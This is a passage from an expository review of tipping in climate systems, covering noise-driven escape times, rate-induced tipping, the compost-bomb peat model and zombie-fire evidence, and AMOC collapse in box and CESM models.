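The ball recovers from a small disturbance in about half a time unit, so even the shortest of these waits is over two thousand recovery times. Reducing the noise by a third, from 0.3 to 0.2, makes the average wait about a thousand times longer. Yet the two cases would look much alike to an observer for a long time, because the ball typically strays only 0.15 from the valley floor with the stronger noise and 0.10 with the weaker, while the hilltop is 1 away.

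A small error in the noise level therefore causes a large error in the estimated escape time. If a researcher estimates σ at 0.2, give or take 10%, the average escape time could be anywhere between about 136,000 and 22 million. An error in the barrier height has a similar effect because the height is in the same exponent, so an escape time calculated from a fitted landscape is usually worth quoting only as an order of magnitude.

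The formula also stops applying when the noise is too strong. At σ = 0.5 it gives an average wait of 33, but σ²/2 is then half the barrier height, and the ball hardly settles in one valley before it leaves for the other.

### The cheapest way out

Around 1970 the mathematicians Wentzell and Freidlin extended the exponential part of the formula to systems with many dimensions, including those without a landscape. They compared whole paths instead of heights. Let f(x) be the velocity the system would have at x without noise. A path that follows f needs no help from the noise, and any other path has a cost

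S = ∫ |dx/dt − f(x)|² dt

which adds up how far the path departs from the noise-free motion at each moment. For weak noise, the probability that the system stays close to a given path is roughly exp(−S/2σ²). (Berglund puts a factor of ½ in front of the integral, which changes the numbers but not the method.) Expensive paths are so much rarer than cheap ones that nearly all escapes follow the cheapest path.

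The *quasipotential* of a state, the substitute for height that Hastings and colleagues describe, is the minimum action needed to reach it from the attractor, over paths of any duration. The average escape time grows as exp(Q/2σ²), where Q is the lowest quasipotential on the basin boundary. If the system has a potential landscape, Q equals 4ΔV, which gives the exponential factor in Kramers' formula. The least-action path to the hilltop is then the ball's natural descent in reverse. Without a landscape, the path out can differ from the reverse of the path back.

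If one point on the boundary has a lower quasipotential than all the others, weak noise almost always drives the system out near that point. In a landscape, this point is the lowest mountain pass, and in more general systems it is typically an edge state. Berglund gives a version of Kramers' formula for landscapes of any dimension, in which a broader pass shortens the wait because more paths fit through it. Mathematicians fully proved that version only in 2004. For systems without a landscape, the quasipotential gives the exponent in the formula, but Berglund knew of no rigorous derivation of the factor that multiplies the exponential.

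*Constructing efficient score functions for rare event simulation in high-dimensional ocean-climate models* (Esclapez, Jacques-Dumas and colleagues, 2026) shows such a passage in a simplified model of the Atlantic circulation with about 10,000 variables. The model has one stable state in which water sinks in the north and another in which it sinks in the south. When noise alone drives the transition, the model approaches its edge state, a nearly symmetric circulation with water sinking at both poles, before it settles into the other stable state.

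The escape itself is quick, even when the wait for it is long. In the double well, the most likely escape path takes about 3 time units to climb from within 0.1 of the valley floor to within 0.1 of the hilltop, whereas the average wait at σ = 0.3 is 1,150 time units. The ball does not climb gradually during the wait, and its position halfway through does not help predict how much longer it will stay.

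### Escape in one jump

The theory so far assumes Gaussian kicks. Very large Gaussian kicks almost never occur, so the system escapes only when many small ones happen to push in the same direction. Some disturbances have heavier tails, such as *α-stable noise*, in which the chance of a kick larger than r falls only as r^(−α) for large r, with α between 0 and 2. If α is 1.75, kicks ten times as large are only about 56 times as rare. Averaging many such kicks does not remove the heavy tail, because their sum has the same kind of distribution. Gaussian noise is the limiting case α = 2.

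Heavy tails open a second way out of the valley, in which one kick throws the ball over the hilltop. Ditlevsen, in *Anomalous jumping in a double-well potential*, works out how long this takes. If w is the horizontal distance from the valley floor to the hilltop, the chance per unit time of a kick larger than w is proportional to (σ/w)^α. The average wait is therefore

T = c·(w/σ)^α

where c depends only on α. The height of the barrier does not appear, because the ball never climbs it.

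In the double well with Gaussian noise of strength 0.2, doubling the height of the landscape would multiply the average wait by about 134,000, but under heavy-tailed noise the wait would stay the same. Cutting the noise by a third makes the Gaussian wait a thousand times longer but only doubles the heavy-tailed one if α is 1.75. Someone who assumes Gaussian noise in a system with heavy tails may therefore conclude that the system will stay in a deep, narrow valley for millions of years, when one large disturbance could push it out much sooner.

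Heavy tails also change where the system spends its time. Under Gaussian noise, the ball spends more time in the deeper valley, often far more. For weak noise with α = 1, Ditlevsen finds that the ball divides its time between two valleys in proportion to their widths, measured from each floor to the hilltop, regardless of their depths.

Near α = 2, the same system can escape by both routes. Ditlevsen simulated a ball moving between a deep valley and a shallow one under noise with α = 1.7. It left the shallow valley mostly through many small kicks adding up, and the deep one through single large jumps. *Escape by jumps and diffusion by α-stable noise across the barrier* (2023) treats the two routes together. It replaces the double well with a single parabolic valley with a cut-off line, for which exact results exist. Imkeller and Pavlyukevich made the theory rigorous. The proof in *First exit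 times of solutions of non-linear stochastic differential equations* separates the rare large jumps from the small movements between them, during which the system has time to settle back towards its attractor.

Interest in heavy-tailed noise comes largely from climate records. Ditlevsen (1999), in *Observation of a-stable noise induced millennial climate changes from an ice-core record*, inferred a noise component with α = 1.75 from Greenland ice. *A model for Dansgaard-Oeschger events and millennial-scale abrupt climate change* (2020) also found the ice-core data consistent with α-stable noise. Because so much depends on α, Hein, Imkeller and Pavlyukevich (2009), in *Estimating parameters for stable processes in climate time series via power variations*, developed a method for estimating it from climate records.

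The formula holds only if the tail of the kick-size distribution extends as far as w. A physical disturbance has some maximum size, and if that maximum is less than w, no single kick can push the system out of the valley. Records contain few kicks of that size, so a claim about single jumps usually extrapolates from a curve fitted to smaller ones. We also cannot tell from the waiting times whether single jumps caused the escapes. Ditlevsen shows that waiting times are exponentially distributed under both kinds of noise, and only their average length differs.

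### Noise during a ramp

A moving valley is easier to leave than one at rest. In the worked example of rate-induced tipping with μ = 1, the position of the ball relative to the sliding landscape was y = x + λ. With noise it obeys

dy = (y² − 1 + v)dt + σdW

where v is the current speed of the ramp. At a fixed v below 1, this describes a ball in a landscape whose barrier has height (4/3)(1 − v)^(3/2). The barrier is 1.33 when the valley is at rest, 0.47 at v = 0.5 and only 0.04 at v = 0.9. The real valley keeps its full depth throughout, but the lag has already carried the ball part of the way up, and the noise has to supply only the rest.

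The *hazard rate* is the probability of escape per unit time for a system that has not yet escaped. Kramers' formula gives it as 1/T when conditions are steady. During a ramp it rises as the barrier shrinks and falls again when the ramp slows. The probability that the system tips at some point is

P = 1 − exp(−H)

where H is the hazard rate added up over the whole ramp. Ritchie and Sieber (2016), in *Probability of noise- and rate-induced tipping*, use this approach but cannot rely on Kramers' formula for the fastest part of the ramp, when the barrier is no longer high compared with the noise. They calculate the hazard from the equation for how the whole distribution of possible positions spreads and drifts. Their simplest version of the sum, which assumes that escape is rare, gives too low a figure once the probability exceeds about 20%. A better approximation works up to about five-sixths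 of the critical rate. Closer to the critical rate, the distribution changes shape too quickly for the approximation to keep up.

These studies use a smooth S-curve ramp instead of a straight one. Clare Perryman found its critical rate exactly. If the forcing rises by a total of L, the noise-free system tips when the top speed exceeds L/(L − 2). For L = 3, the critical rate is 3, compared with 2.16 for the straight ramp. It is higher because the S-curve reaches its top speed only for a moment. The limits for short and very long ramps are the same as for the straight ramp.

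With noise, this line is replaced by a probability of tipping that rises with speed. Ritchie and Sieber simulated the S-curve with L = 6 for many combinations of speed and noise. Slow ramps with weak noise almost never tipped the system. At the critical rate, with their strongest noise (σ ≈ 0.63), about 70% of runs tipped. Very weak noise should tip about half the runs at that speed, because without noise the ball would end up balanced on the hilltop. Above the critical rate, noise can by chance prevent tipping. Setting a speed limit for a noisy system therefore requires choosing a tolerable probability of tipping.

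The noise affects how far below the critical rate a system is still at risk of tipping. Slyman and Jones (2022), in *Rate and Noise-Induced Tipping Working in Concert*, ran 3,000 simulations at three quarters of the critical rate, with L = 3 and σ = 0.15. The ramp alone would never have tipped the system, and the noise alone would have taken far more than 10¹² time units on average to do so. Each run lasted only 30 time units, but the ramp and noise together tipped the system in 193 runs, about 6%.

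The minimum action S of the paths explains the difference. Slyman and Jones prove that at every ramp speed up to the critical one, a path leads from the old valley floor to the new hilltop during the ramp. They show numerically that this path has a far lower action than noise-driven escape before or after the ramp. The last column below converts their values of S into the factor exp(−S/2σ²) for σ = 0.15.

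| Speed, as a share of the critical rate | Cost S of the cheapest path | exp(−S/2σ²) |
|---|---|---|
| 83% | 0.023 | 0.60 |
| 75% | 0.054 | 0.30 |
| 56% | 0.226 | 0.007 |
| 38% | 0.684 | 0.0000003 |
| no ramp | 5.333 | about 10⁻⁵² |

These factors are not probabilities (at 75% of the critical rate, the factor is 0.30 and 6% of runs tipped), but they show how steeply the risk of tipping falls as the ramp slows. Slyman and Jones conclude that noise can tip a system "well below" the critical rate. At this noise level, that is true at 75% of the critical rate but hardly at 38%, where escape is still vastly more likely than without a ramp but too rare to matter in practice.

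### The likeliest moment of tipping

The decisive part of the climb happens close to the moment when the ramp is fastest. On Slyman and Jones's most likely path, the ball is exactly halfway between the valley floor and the hilltop at that moment. The hillside is steepest there, so the fastest part of the ramp carries the ball past the hardest part of the slope.

Escape can lag behind the fastest rise in forcing because the system takes time to leave the stable state. In *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping*, Ritchie and Sieber (2015) studied a ramp at 94% of the critical rate with noise of σ ≈ 0.13, in which about 36% of runs escaped. Escapes were most frequent about 1.5 time units after the forcing rose fastest, when it had almost stopped rising. Because this delay depends on the threshold used to define escape, they also measured when the most likely path crosses the true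 threshold between tracking and tipping. Under weak noise, this crossing came around one time unit after the fastest rise, and the delay grew as the noise weakened.

Ritchie and Sieber find this path by maximising the probability of a path between a starting point in the valley and an end point well beyond the hilltop. They begin with a trivial path that stays in the valley, move its end point outwards in small steps, and then vary the travel time. The travel time must be left free because fixing it can distort the path. When they fix it at 30 time units, the best path climbs to the hilltop, stays there for most of the remaining time and then rolls down the other side. The long fixed time causes this pause, which disappears when the travel time is free to vary. The resulting path matches the peak of the escapes calculated directly from the spreading distribution.

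### Hazard rates and dates

Ditlevsen and Johnsen (2010), in *Tipping points*, describe noise-induced climate shifts as having "very limited predictability". Researchers cannot predict the date of such a shift, but they can estimate the system's hazard rate from a model or from past escapes.

Under weak noise and steady conditions, escape times follow an exponential distribution, as Martin Day proved in 1983. The probability that a system is still in its valley after s times the average wait is e^(−s). In the double well at σ = 0.3, where the average wait is 1,150 time units, a tenth of runs escape within the first 121 and a tenth last longer than 2,600. A ball that has stayed in the valley for 5,000 time units is as likely to escape in the next hundred as one that arrived recently, so neither a long quiet period nor a recent escape makes another escape more likely.

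An insurer can use a hazard rate without knowing when escapes will happen, but the rate may be poorly known. A rate calculated from a model is subject to the thousandfold sensitivity to noise. One can also estimate the rate by counting past escapes, but the relative error shrinks only with the square root of their number, so ten escapes determine the rate to within about a third. Many systems of interest have also never been observed to escape, which leaves nothing to count.

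When escapes are rare, running a large model many times to estimate their probability takes too much computation. Esclapez and colleagues instead use trajectory-adaptive multilevel splitting. This method starts a set of runs and scores each by how far it has moved towards a collapse. It then discards the lowest-scoring runs, replaces them with copies of better ones that continue under fresh noise, and repeats this until the runs have collapsed or reached the deadline. Counting the discarded runs makes it possible to recover the true probability from this biased sample. The ideal score would be the probability that a run in a given state collapses before the deadline, but that is what the method is meant to find. Esclapez and colleagues therefore start with a rough score and improve it using the runs already produced. To decide whether a run has crossed the basin boundary by the deadline,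 they hold the forcing steady, switch off the noise and see where the model settles.

During a ramp, it is easier to predict when a system would tip than whether it will tip at all. In Slyman and Jones's runs at 75% of the critical rate, the ramp was steepest 10 time units after the start. For noise strengths from 0.25 down to 0.08, the runs that tipped crossed the threshold at average times between 9.7 and 10.5. Under steady conditions, the same reduction in noise would have lengthened the average wait by more than a hundred orders of magnitude. Weaker noise made tipping rarer during the ramp but had little effect on when it happened, because the barrier was low only briefly. Once the ramp ended, the barrier returned to its full height, and the runs that had not tipped were about as safe as before the ramp.

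## Small climate models: global energy balance and overheating peat

Small climate models replace the ball and the valley with measurable quantities, such as the temperature of an ocean or the carbon in a square metre of soil. They leave out too much to be useful for forecasting, but researchers can inspect every step from cause to collapse. A model of the Earth's heat balance shows all three kinds of tipping in a single equation. A model of self-heating peat has since led to a claim about real fires that field researchers can check.

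### A planet in one equation

Ashwin and colleagues use a model that Fraedrich published in 1979 and to which Sutera later added noise. Its only variable, T, is the average temperature of a well-mixed ocean layer, 30 metres deep, that covers 70.8% of the Earth's surface. The temperature rises when the planet absorbs more energy than it gives off:

c·dT/dt = ¼·m·I₀·(1 − a(T)) − B·T⁴

The first term on the right is incoming radiation. I₀ is the strength of sunlight, 1,366 watts per square metre, and it is divided by four because a sphere has four times the area of the disc that catches the light. The factor m is normally 1 and allows for changes in the Earth's orbit or in the Sun. The *albedo*, a(T), is the share of sunlight the planet reflects. The second term is outgoing radiation, which grows with the fourth power of temperature. B is a constant, and c is the heat capacity of the ocean layer.

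When the planet cools, ice spreads and reflects more sunlight, which cools the planet further. The model represents this ice-albedo feedback by making albedo depend on temperature, a(T) = a₂ − b₂T². With the standard values of a₂ and b₂, incoming and outgoing radiation balance at two temperatures. The balance at about 291.6 kelvin (K), or 18°C, is stable. The other, at about 281.3 K, is the threshold below which the planet reflects so much light that it keeps cooling.

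For R-tipping, Ashwin and colleagues hold sunlight constant and make the albedo depend more steeply on temperature, following a smooth S-curve from one setting to another. The stable temperature rises to about 303 K and the threshold to about 293.5 K. They stay roughly ten degrees apart, so the system comes no closer to a bifurcation. The parameter ρ sets the speed of the change. At ρ = 0.18 per year, the ocean temperature lags behind the stable temperature but recovers. It fails to recover at 0.19, so the critical rate is near 0.185 per year. At that rate, the middle 80% of the change takes about 24 years, while the ocean layer needs about 26 years to close most of a gap between its temperature and the stable one.

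This change would warm the planet by almost twelve degrees if made slowly, but it sends the planet into a deep freeze if made quickly. The cause is threshold instability. The old stable temperature of 291.6 K lies below the new threshold, so if the change is fast, the threshold rises past the ocean's temperature before the ocean can warm enough to stay above it.

The N-tipping run keeps every parameter fixed and adds noise with a variance of 1 per year. This noise typically moves the temperature about 3.6 degrees from equilibrium, and eventually it carries the ocean past the threshold ten degrees away. Kramers' formula would put the average wait at roughly 600 years, though the noise is a little too strong for the formula to apply. Sutera's earlier study found a characteristic time of 100,000 years for jumps between warm and cold climates, which matches the observed average. The match is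 weak evidence, because cutting the variance in the N-tipping run to a fifth would raise the formula's estimate from 600 years to about 100,000. Ashwin and colleagues add that random jumps do not explain why the observed transitions seem to be periodic.

The B-tipping example uses a gentler albedo curve and reduces the solar factor m by 0.0004 a year. As m falls, the stable temperature and the threshold approach each other and merge at a fold. Calculated from the parameters, the fold lies at m ≈ 0.76, so the run has to remove almost a quarter of the sunlight, which takes about 600 years.

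These runs show that one familiar piece of physics is enough for each mechanism, but their numbers are not realistic for the Earth. With the albedo settings at the start of the R-tipping run, the fold lies only about 0.1% below today's sunlight, so a slight dimming would freeze the planet. Ashwin and colleagues name no physical process that would steepen the albedo curve within a few decades. The model also has no stable cold state, so the temperature keeps falling, and below about 200 K the albedo formula makes the planet reflect more light than it receives. Because the model has only one variable, it cannot show the kind of R-tipping found in peat, which depends on a second, slower variable.

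### The compost bomb

Peat is partly decayed plant matter that builds up in wet ground. Microbes feed on its carbon and give off heat, as they do in a garden compost heap. Luke and Cox (2010), in *Soil carbon and climate change*, analysed what happens when the microbes produce heat faster than it can escape, and they called the result the compost-bomb instability. Their model follows the soil temperature T and the amount of carbon C under each square metre of ground:

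c·dT/dt = A·C·r(T) − h·(T − Tₐ)

dC/dt = P − C·r(T)

The forcing is the air temperature, Tₐ. In the first equation, microbial heat warms the soil and contact with the air cools it. In the second, plant litter adds carbon and microbes remove it. Wieczorek and colleagues use these values in their analysis of the model:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| P, carbon added by litter | 1.055 kg per m² per year |
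| r(T), share of the carbon decomposed | 0.01 per year at 0°C, multiplied by 2.5 for every 10°C |
| A, heat released per kg of carbon | 39 million joules |
| h, heat lost to the air | 5.05 million joules per m² per year, for each degree of difference |
| c, heat capacity of the soil | 2.5 million joules per m² per °C |

Warmer soil makes the microbes work faster, and the heat they release warms the soil further. Two processes limit this feedback. Heat escapes to the air over about half a year, and the microbes use up their food supply over decades.

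These checks are sufficient at any fixed air temperature. In equilibrium the microbes can decompose only as much carbon as the litter supplies, so they produce the same amount of heat in a cold climate as in a warm one. That heat keeps the soil about 8.1°C warmer than the air. The carbon store is smaller in a warmer climate, falling from 50 kg per square metre when the air is at 0°C to 20 kg when it is at 10°C. The equilibrium is stable because, at a gap of 8.1°C, an extra degree of soil temperature increases heat loss by more than it increases heat production. That would stop being true at a gap of 10.9°C, but the equilibrium gap stays at about 8.1°C whatever the fixed air temperature.

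Steady warming brings the soil closer to overheating. Each degree makes the microbes work almost 10% faster, so the carbon store has to shrink by about 9% before heat production returns to its old level. But the microbes initially consume only about 2% of the store a year, and fresh litter replaces most of what they use. The store therefore shrinks too slowly to offset the warming, and the extra heat widens the temperature gap between soil and air. Once the gap passes 10.9°C, heat production grows faster than heat loss, and the soil temperature rises rapidly until the microbes have used up much of the carbon.

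The critical rate of warming is roughly the margin between the two gaps, 2.8°C, multiplied by the decomposition rate at the danger point, 2.7% a year, which gives 0.075°C a year. Wieczorek and colleagues' fuller formula gives about 0.08°C a year, and their simulations with the soil's actual heat capacity give about 0.09°C. Luke and Cox's experiments gave a similar result, suggesting that long-term warming equivalent to 10°C per century might be enough to make drying organic soils overheat.

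Wieczorek and colleagues simulated warming at three rates, starting from equilibrium with the air at 0°C. At 0.075°C a year, the soil tracked its equilibrium. At 0.09°C a year, it overheated once, lost much of its carbon and then returned to tracking its equilibrium. At 0.3°C a year, it overheated twice. Just above the critical rate, the soil takes about 20 years to reach 100°C, while the air warms by less than 2°C. The same 2°C spread over a century would leave the soil in its normal state.

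Wieczorek and colleagues later corrected part of the mathematics. Their geometric condition for a critical rate is sufficient but not necessary, and such systems may have several separate ranges of speed that cause an excursion. The correction does not change the figures for peat.

Those figures depend on where the peat is and what covers it. Luke and Cox expect the instability mainly in drying, porous soils under an insulating layer of moss or lichen. In their formula, the critical rate more than doubles if heat escapes twice as easily. For a starting temperature of −10°C, the critical rate falls to about 0.03°C a year, because slower decomposition takes longer to deplete the soil carbon. This result needs caution, since the equations leave out water and ice, and soil at that temperature is frozen for much of the year.

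Wieczorek and colleagues cite the Russian peat fires of 2010 as strong empirical evidence that peat becomes unstable in warm, dry weather. The fires are evidence that hot, dry peat burns, but they don't show that microbes ignited it. A University of Exeter press release, *Soil microbes define dangerous rates of climate change* (2010), described a link between microbes and the fires only as a possibility that the team was exploring.

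### Seasons and soil depth

Warming of 8 or 9°C per century is fast for a climate trend, but the air warms far faster than that every spring. The single-box model is also crude because it gives the whole soil one temperature. Soil with depth should be less prone to overheating, because heat that builds up in one layer can spread into cooler ones.

A soil-column model tests both points. In the model, carbon density decreases exponentially with depth, heat diffuses vertically, and the air temperature above the soil follows a yearly cycle. The amount of carbon is held fixed because microbes can consume only a small part of it within a year.

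Diffusion does not prevent the runaway. With the model's standard parameters, a seasonal swing of around 30°C either side of the average is enough to trigger it, and in one run with a swing of 32.5°C the runaway occurred after five months. Parts of Siberia have seasonal swings of about that size. A daily swing would have to be about 100°C either side of the average to have the same effect, because heat does not penetrate far into the soil in a single day.

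The column tips at a lower level of warming than the single box. Heat production rises exponentially with temperature, so a layer five degrees warmer than average raises the total by more than a layer five degrees cooler lowers it. A model that uses the average temperature therefore underestimates the heat produced.

With the carbon held constant, however, the column has no equilibrium above a certain air temperature, so it tips through a bifurcation. The speed of warming matters only when the carbon can decline, because slow warming then gives the store time to shrink before the air reaches the critical temperature.

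The critical warming also varies widely with the parameters. In the column, a rapid and lasting rise of the order of 10°C may be enough to cause a runaway. With the values in the table above and the carbon held at 50 kg, the single box loses its equilibrium once the air warms by only about 0.4°C. A soil this close to losing its equilibrium is bound to have a low critical rate.

Another problem with applying the seasonal result to Siberia is that the column starts with the carbon that would build up in a climate without seasons. Real peat there has been through thousands of hot summers, which sped up decomposition and kept the store smaller than the model assumes. The model also leaves out soil moisture, which affects how fast the microbes work. The model removes one reason for dismissing the compost bomb, that heat would spread out harmlessly, but it doesn't show that any particular peatland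 is at risk.

### The zombie-fire hypothesis

Some peat fires, popularly known as zombie fires, disappear from the surface in autumn, smoulder underground through the winter and flare up again in spring. O'Sullivan, Mulchrone and Wieczorek (2022), in *Rate-Induced Tipping to Metastable Zombie Fires*, propose that the compost bomb is a main cause of them.

Their model changes one part of Luke and Cox's equations. In the original, decomposition speeds up without limit and the soil reaches unrealistically high temperatures. In theirs, microbes die off when the soil gets too hot, at around 70°C in the main simulation. The warming then stalls near that temperature, and the soil stays hot for years while the surviving microbes decompose the carbon. This hot state is *metastable*, meaning it lasts a long time but not forever. The soil still has only one true equilibrium at each air temperature,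 and it reaches the hot state by crossing a quasithreshold, so there is a narrow range of critical rates instead of a single one.

O'Sullivan and colleagues drive the model with seasonal temperatures based on records from Cherskii, in northern Siberia. The soil starts at −10°C with 120 kg of carbon per square metre, equivalent to a layer about 3.6 metres deep. Its temperature follows the seasons until a summer heatwave about twenty years into the run tips it into the hot state. The soil stays hot for more than a decade and loses most of its carbon. For over a century afterwards, it is cooler than at the start while the carbon builds up again.

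In a second simulation, the average air temperature rises by 4°C over 200 years, and the soil tips after only about 1.1°C of warming. The average rate of 2°C per century is far below the 8 or 9°C per century in the earlier analysis. The colder setting probably explains part of the difference, because the critical rate depends strongly on the starting temperature.

O'Sullivan and colleagues note that their results agree well with a more detailed permafrost model, in which Khvorostyanov and colleagues found in 2008 that fast warming produced a runaway. The agreement is reassuring about the mathematics, but it cannot confirm that microbial heat accumulates in the soil in the field, because that is an assumption of both models.

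Self-heating is the main cause of fires at composting facilities. *Zombie fires in the Arctic smoulder underground and refuse to die*, an article in The Conversation, attributes a large fire near London in the 2022 heatwave to a compost pile that probably ignited by itself. The article concludes of zombie fires that "it is not the heat, it is the rate", but the paper presents this idea only as a hypothesis. The model also doesn't simulate ignition. Peat smoulders at several hundred degrees, and the equations contain no chemistry that would take the soil from 70°C to ignition.

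### What field studies have found

The usual, simpler explanation is that a surface wildfire burns down into the soil, and hotspots survive there after rain or cold puts out the flames. The review *Smouldering wildfires in peatlands, forests and the arctic* (2021) describes how topsoil and snow insulate these hotspots until spring, when the fire can resurface near where it went out. Laboratory peat fires have survived temperatures below −35°C, so a fire that is already burning does not need microbes to last through the winter.

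Satellite and field records from Alaska and Canada's Northwest Territories fit this account. *Overwintering fires in boreal forests* (2021) found that these fires follow hot summers with many large fires and deep burning into organic soil. Overwintering fires made up 0.8% of the area burned between 2002 and 2018. The link with hot summers is consistent with both explanations, because a heatwave would favour both surface wildfires and microbial overheating. The link with large fire years is harder to explain by microbial overheating, unless the same weather caused both the large fires and the overheating.

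O'Sullivan and colleagues write that zombie (overwintering) fires can release hundreds of megatonnes of carbon a year. According to *Peatland fires in Alaska will double by the end of the century* (2025), overwintering fires in Alaska and the Northwest Territories released a total of about 3.5 megatonnes from 2002 to 2018, and 64% of that came from one warm, dry season. All Arctic wildfires released 143 megatonnes in the record year of 2020. O'Sullivan and colleagues' figure may include tropical peat fires, which their paper also mentions, but it is not a reliable estimate for zombie fires in the far north.

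A widespread compost bomb could still release far more carbon than past fires have, since northern peat holds roughly as much carbon as the atmosphere. The closest large-scale assessment covers permafrost, much of which is not peat. *No respite from permafrost-thaw impacts* (2024) argues that thaw can be rapid and irreversible locally, while total thaw across the Arctic increases nearly in proportion to warming. Local R-tipping would fit that pattern if patches of soil tipped at different times.

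*Overwintering fires can occur in both peatlands and upland forests* (Baltzer, Walker and colleagues, 2025) was the first study to examine overwintering fires on the ground, at burned sites in the Northwest Territories and Alaska. The team had expected to find the fires in peatlands, Baltzer told Cabin Radio, but many had overwintered in upland forest, where tree roots and trunks smouldered under the snow. The organic layer in these forests was often less than 29 centimetres thick, compared with 3.6 metres in the simulated soil, and microbial overheating in deep peat cannot explain fires where the layer is this thin.

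The same fieldwork also complicates the usual explanation. Baltzer and colleagues found that fires did not overwinter in the most severely burned spots, although the earlier satellite study had linked overwintering to deep burning. This finding leaves open why some hotspots survive and others die out, but it does not support the idea that microbes started the fire.

None of this rules out self-heating in deep, dry peat, because researchers have mostly looked for fires that survived the winter, not fires that began underground. *Peat fires contribute disproportionately to Siberian fire carbon emissions* (2026), for example, counts fires as overwintering on the presumption that they went out on the surface at the end of one season and flared up later. Such a search would miss a fire that did not start from an earlier one. Temperature probes in deep peat would be a better test. If the hypothesis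 is right, some soils where nothing has burned should keep warming after a heatwave has passed.

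## Ocean circulation models: fast forcing and random variability

The evidence about the AMOC comes from models, because nobody can warm a real ocean at two different speeds and compare the results. These models range from two boxes of water to full climate simulations. In several, a fast change shuts the circulation down but a slow change to the same conditions does not. In others, runs with identical forcing end differently by chance.

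### The salt-advection feedback

The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) carries warm, salty surface water north through the Atlantic, where it cools, becomes dense enough to sink, and returns south at depth. Soons, Grafke and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of an AMOC Overshoot in a Box Model*, put the heat it carries at about 1.5 million billion watts, which is a major reason for western Europe's mild climate. The salt it carries makes the northern water denser. If the circulation weakens, less salt arrives, the northern water becomes fresher and less dense, less of it sinks, and the circulation weakens further. This loop is called the *salt-advection feedback*. Oceanographers measure the flow in sverdrups (Sv, one million cubic metres per second), and the real AMOC carries about 17 Sv. Adding fresh water to the North Atlantic in a model is called *hosing*.

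Henry Stommel showed in 1961 that the feedback can produce two stable states. Alkhayuon, Ashwin and colleagues (2019), in *Basin bifurcations, oscillatory instability and rate-induced thresholds for AMOC*, write his two-box model without physical units:

dT/dt = η₁ − T(1 + |T − S|)

dS/dt = η₂ − S(η₃ + |T − S|)

T and S are the differences in temperature and salinity between low and high latitudes. The temperature difference drives the flow and the salinity difference opposes it, so the strength of the circulation is T − S. The flow also reduces both differences by mixing, so |T − S| appears in each equation. The constants η₁ and η₂ are the strengths of the thermal and freshwater forcing, and η₃ is small if the surface restores salinity more slowly than temperature.

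With η₁ = 3, η₃ = 0.3 and η₂ = 1, the circulation can settle at a strength of 0.76 or at −0.04, which is a weak flow in the opposite direction. An unstable state at 0.06 separates the two. Both stable states exist for η₂ between 0.9 and about 1.22. At the upper limit, the strong circulation disappears in a fold bifurcation, which is the standard picture of an AMOC collapse as B-tipping.

### Rate effects in simpler models

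Stocker and Schmittner (1997) raised CO2 to the same final concentration at different speeds in a model with three ocean basins, each averaged from east to west. The circulation survived the slow rise but collapsed after the fast one. Van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra (2026), in *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change*, count this among the first examples of rate-dependent tipping in the AMOC.

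Alkhayuon and colleagues explain how such a result can arise, using a five-box model matched to the global climate model FAMOUS. They reduced it to three boxes by fixing the salinity of the two that vary least. With settings for doubled CO2, the strong circulation loses stability at a subcritical Hopf bifurcation when hosing reaches 0.389 Sv. Before that, at about 0.356 Sv, its basin of attraction suddenly shrinks from an unlimited region to a small one. The circulation is still stable, but it can withstand only small disturbances.

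They then raised the hosing to 0.37 Sv, just short of the bifurcation, and held it there for centuries. The circulation was still inside its shrunken basin of attraction if the hosing had risen slowly. If the rise was fast, the circulation was still near its old equilibrium, which now lay outside the basin (threshold instability), and it collapsed. When hosing rose over 100 years and stayed at its peak for 400, the circulation recovered if the hosing then fell back over 310 years but collapsed if it fell over 320. All this happens within 5% of the bifurcation, so the example demonstrates R-tipping only in a circulation that is already close to losing its stability.

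Lohmann and Ditlevsen (2021), in *Risk of tipping the overturning circulation*, used a global ocean model with chaotic dynamics instead of a box model. They increased the flow of meltwater over periods that, according to Courthouse News, ranged from 10 to 150 years. Fast increases made the AMOC collapse even though the meltwater never crossed a critical level, while slower increases to the same level did not. The chaos also made the collapses hard to predict. The model's threshold is irregular and looks fractal to Ritchie and colleagues, so a single run at each speed is weak evidence.

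### The 2026 CO2 experiment

Studies with more complete climate models had mostly examined how the speed of warming affects the amount of weakening, not whether speed alone can cause a collapse. Van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra addressed the second question in a paper that first appeared in February 2026 and was published in *Nature Climate Change* that August. They used the Community Earth System Model (CESM), which simulates the ocean and sea ice on a grid of about 1° and the atmosphere and land on a grid of about 2°.

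Van Westen and colleagues started from an earlier simulation, described in *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course* (van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra, 2024). It kept greenhouse gases at pre-industrial levels and increased hosing by 0.0003 Sv a year, reaching 0.66 Sv after 2,200 years. The AMOC collapsed at a fold near 0.5 Sv. For the new experiment, they stopped the increase at 0.45 Sv and kept the hosing fixed from then on. After 500 years, once the climate had settled, they raised CO2 linearly from 284.7 parts per million (ppm) to about four times that level, at three speeds.

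| CO2 rise per year | Length of run | Start of collapse | CO2 at the start of collapse | Warming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 ppm | 1,750 years | none | – | 5.5°C by the end |
| 2.5 ppm | 350 years | year 139 | about 632 ppm | 2.02°C at the start of collapse |
| 5.0 ppm | 175 years | year 78 | about 675 ppm | 1.99°C at the start of collapse |

The slow run kept a strong AMOC for another thousand years or so after passing 2°C of warming. The two faster runs alone would suggest a threshold at 2°C, because they agree to within a few hundredths of a degree. The slow run was also warmer than the faster runs at the same CO2 level, since the climate had more time to respond. At doubled CO2 it had warmed by about 2.2°C, compared with about 1.7°C in the fastest run. Neither the CO2 level nor the temperature can therefore explain why the slow run behaved differently.

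The energy balance at the top of the atmosphere supports the explanation that the slow run was tracking. The surplus of incoming over outgoing energy stayed at about 0.5 watts per square metre in that run, so the lag did not grow. In the faster runs the surplus kept increasing.

Atmospheric CO2 rose by an average of 2.6 ppm a year between 2015 and 2025, slightly faster than in the middle run. This does not show that CO2 is rising faster than the real AMOC's critical rate, because the experiment places that rate only between 0.5 and 2.5 ppm a year, and only for a model with 0.45 Sv of added fresh water.

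An earlier version of the paper by van Westen and colleagues also gave a critical warming rate of 0.29°C per decade. They calculated it by assuming that a collapse begins in 2060 at 2.5°C and dividing the remaining warming by the remaining time, so it is the warming rate along an expected path, not a measured limit. Their simulations point to a lower value, since the run at 2.5 ppm a year warmed by an average of only about 0.15°C per decade before its collapse began.

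### Surface water and deep water

The AMOC continues only if surface water in the north becomes as dense as the water that flows south at depth. Warming makes both less dense, and its effect on the circulation depends on whether they do so at the same rate.

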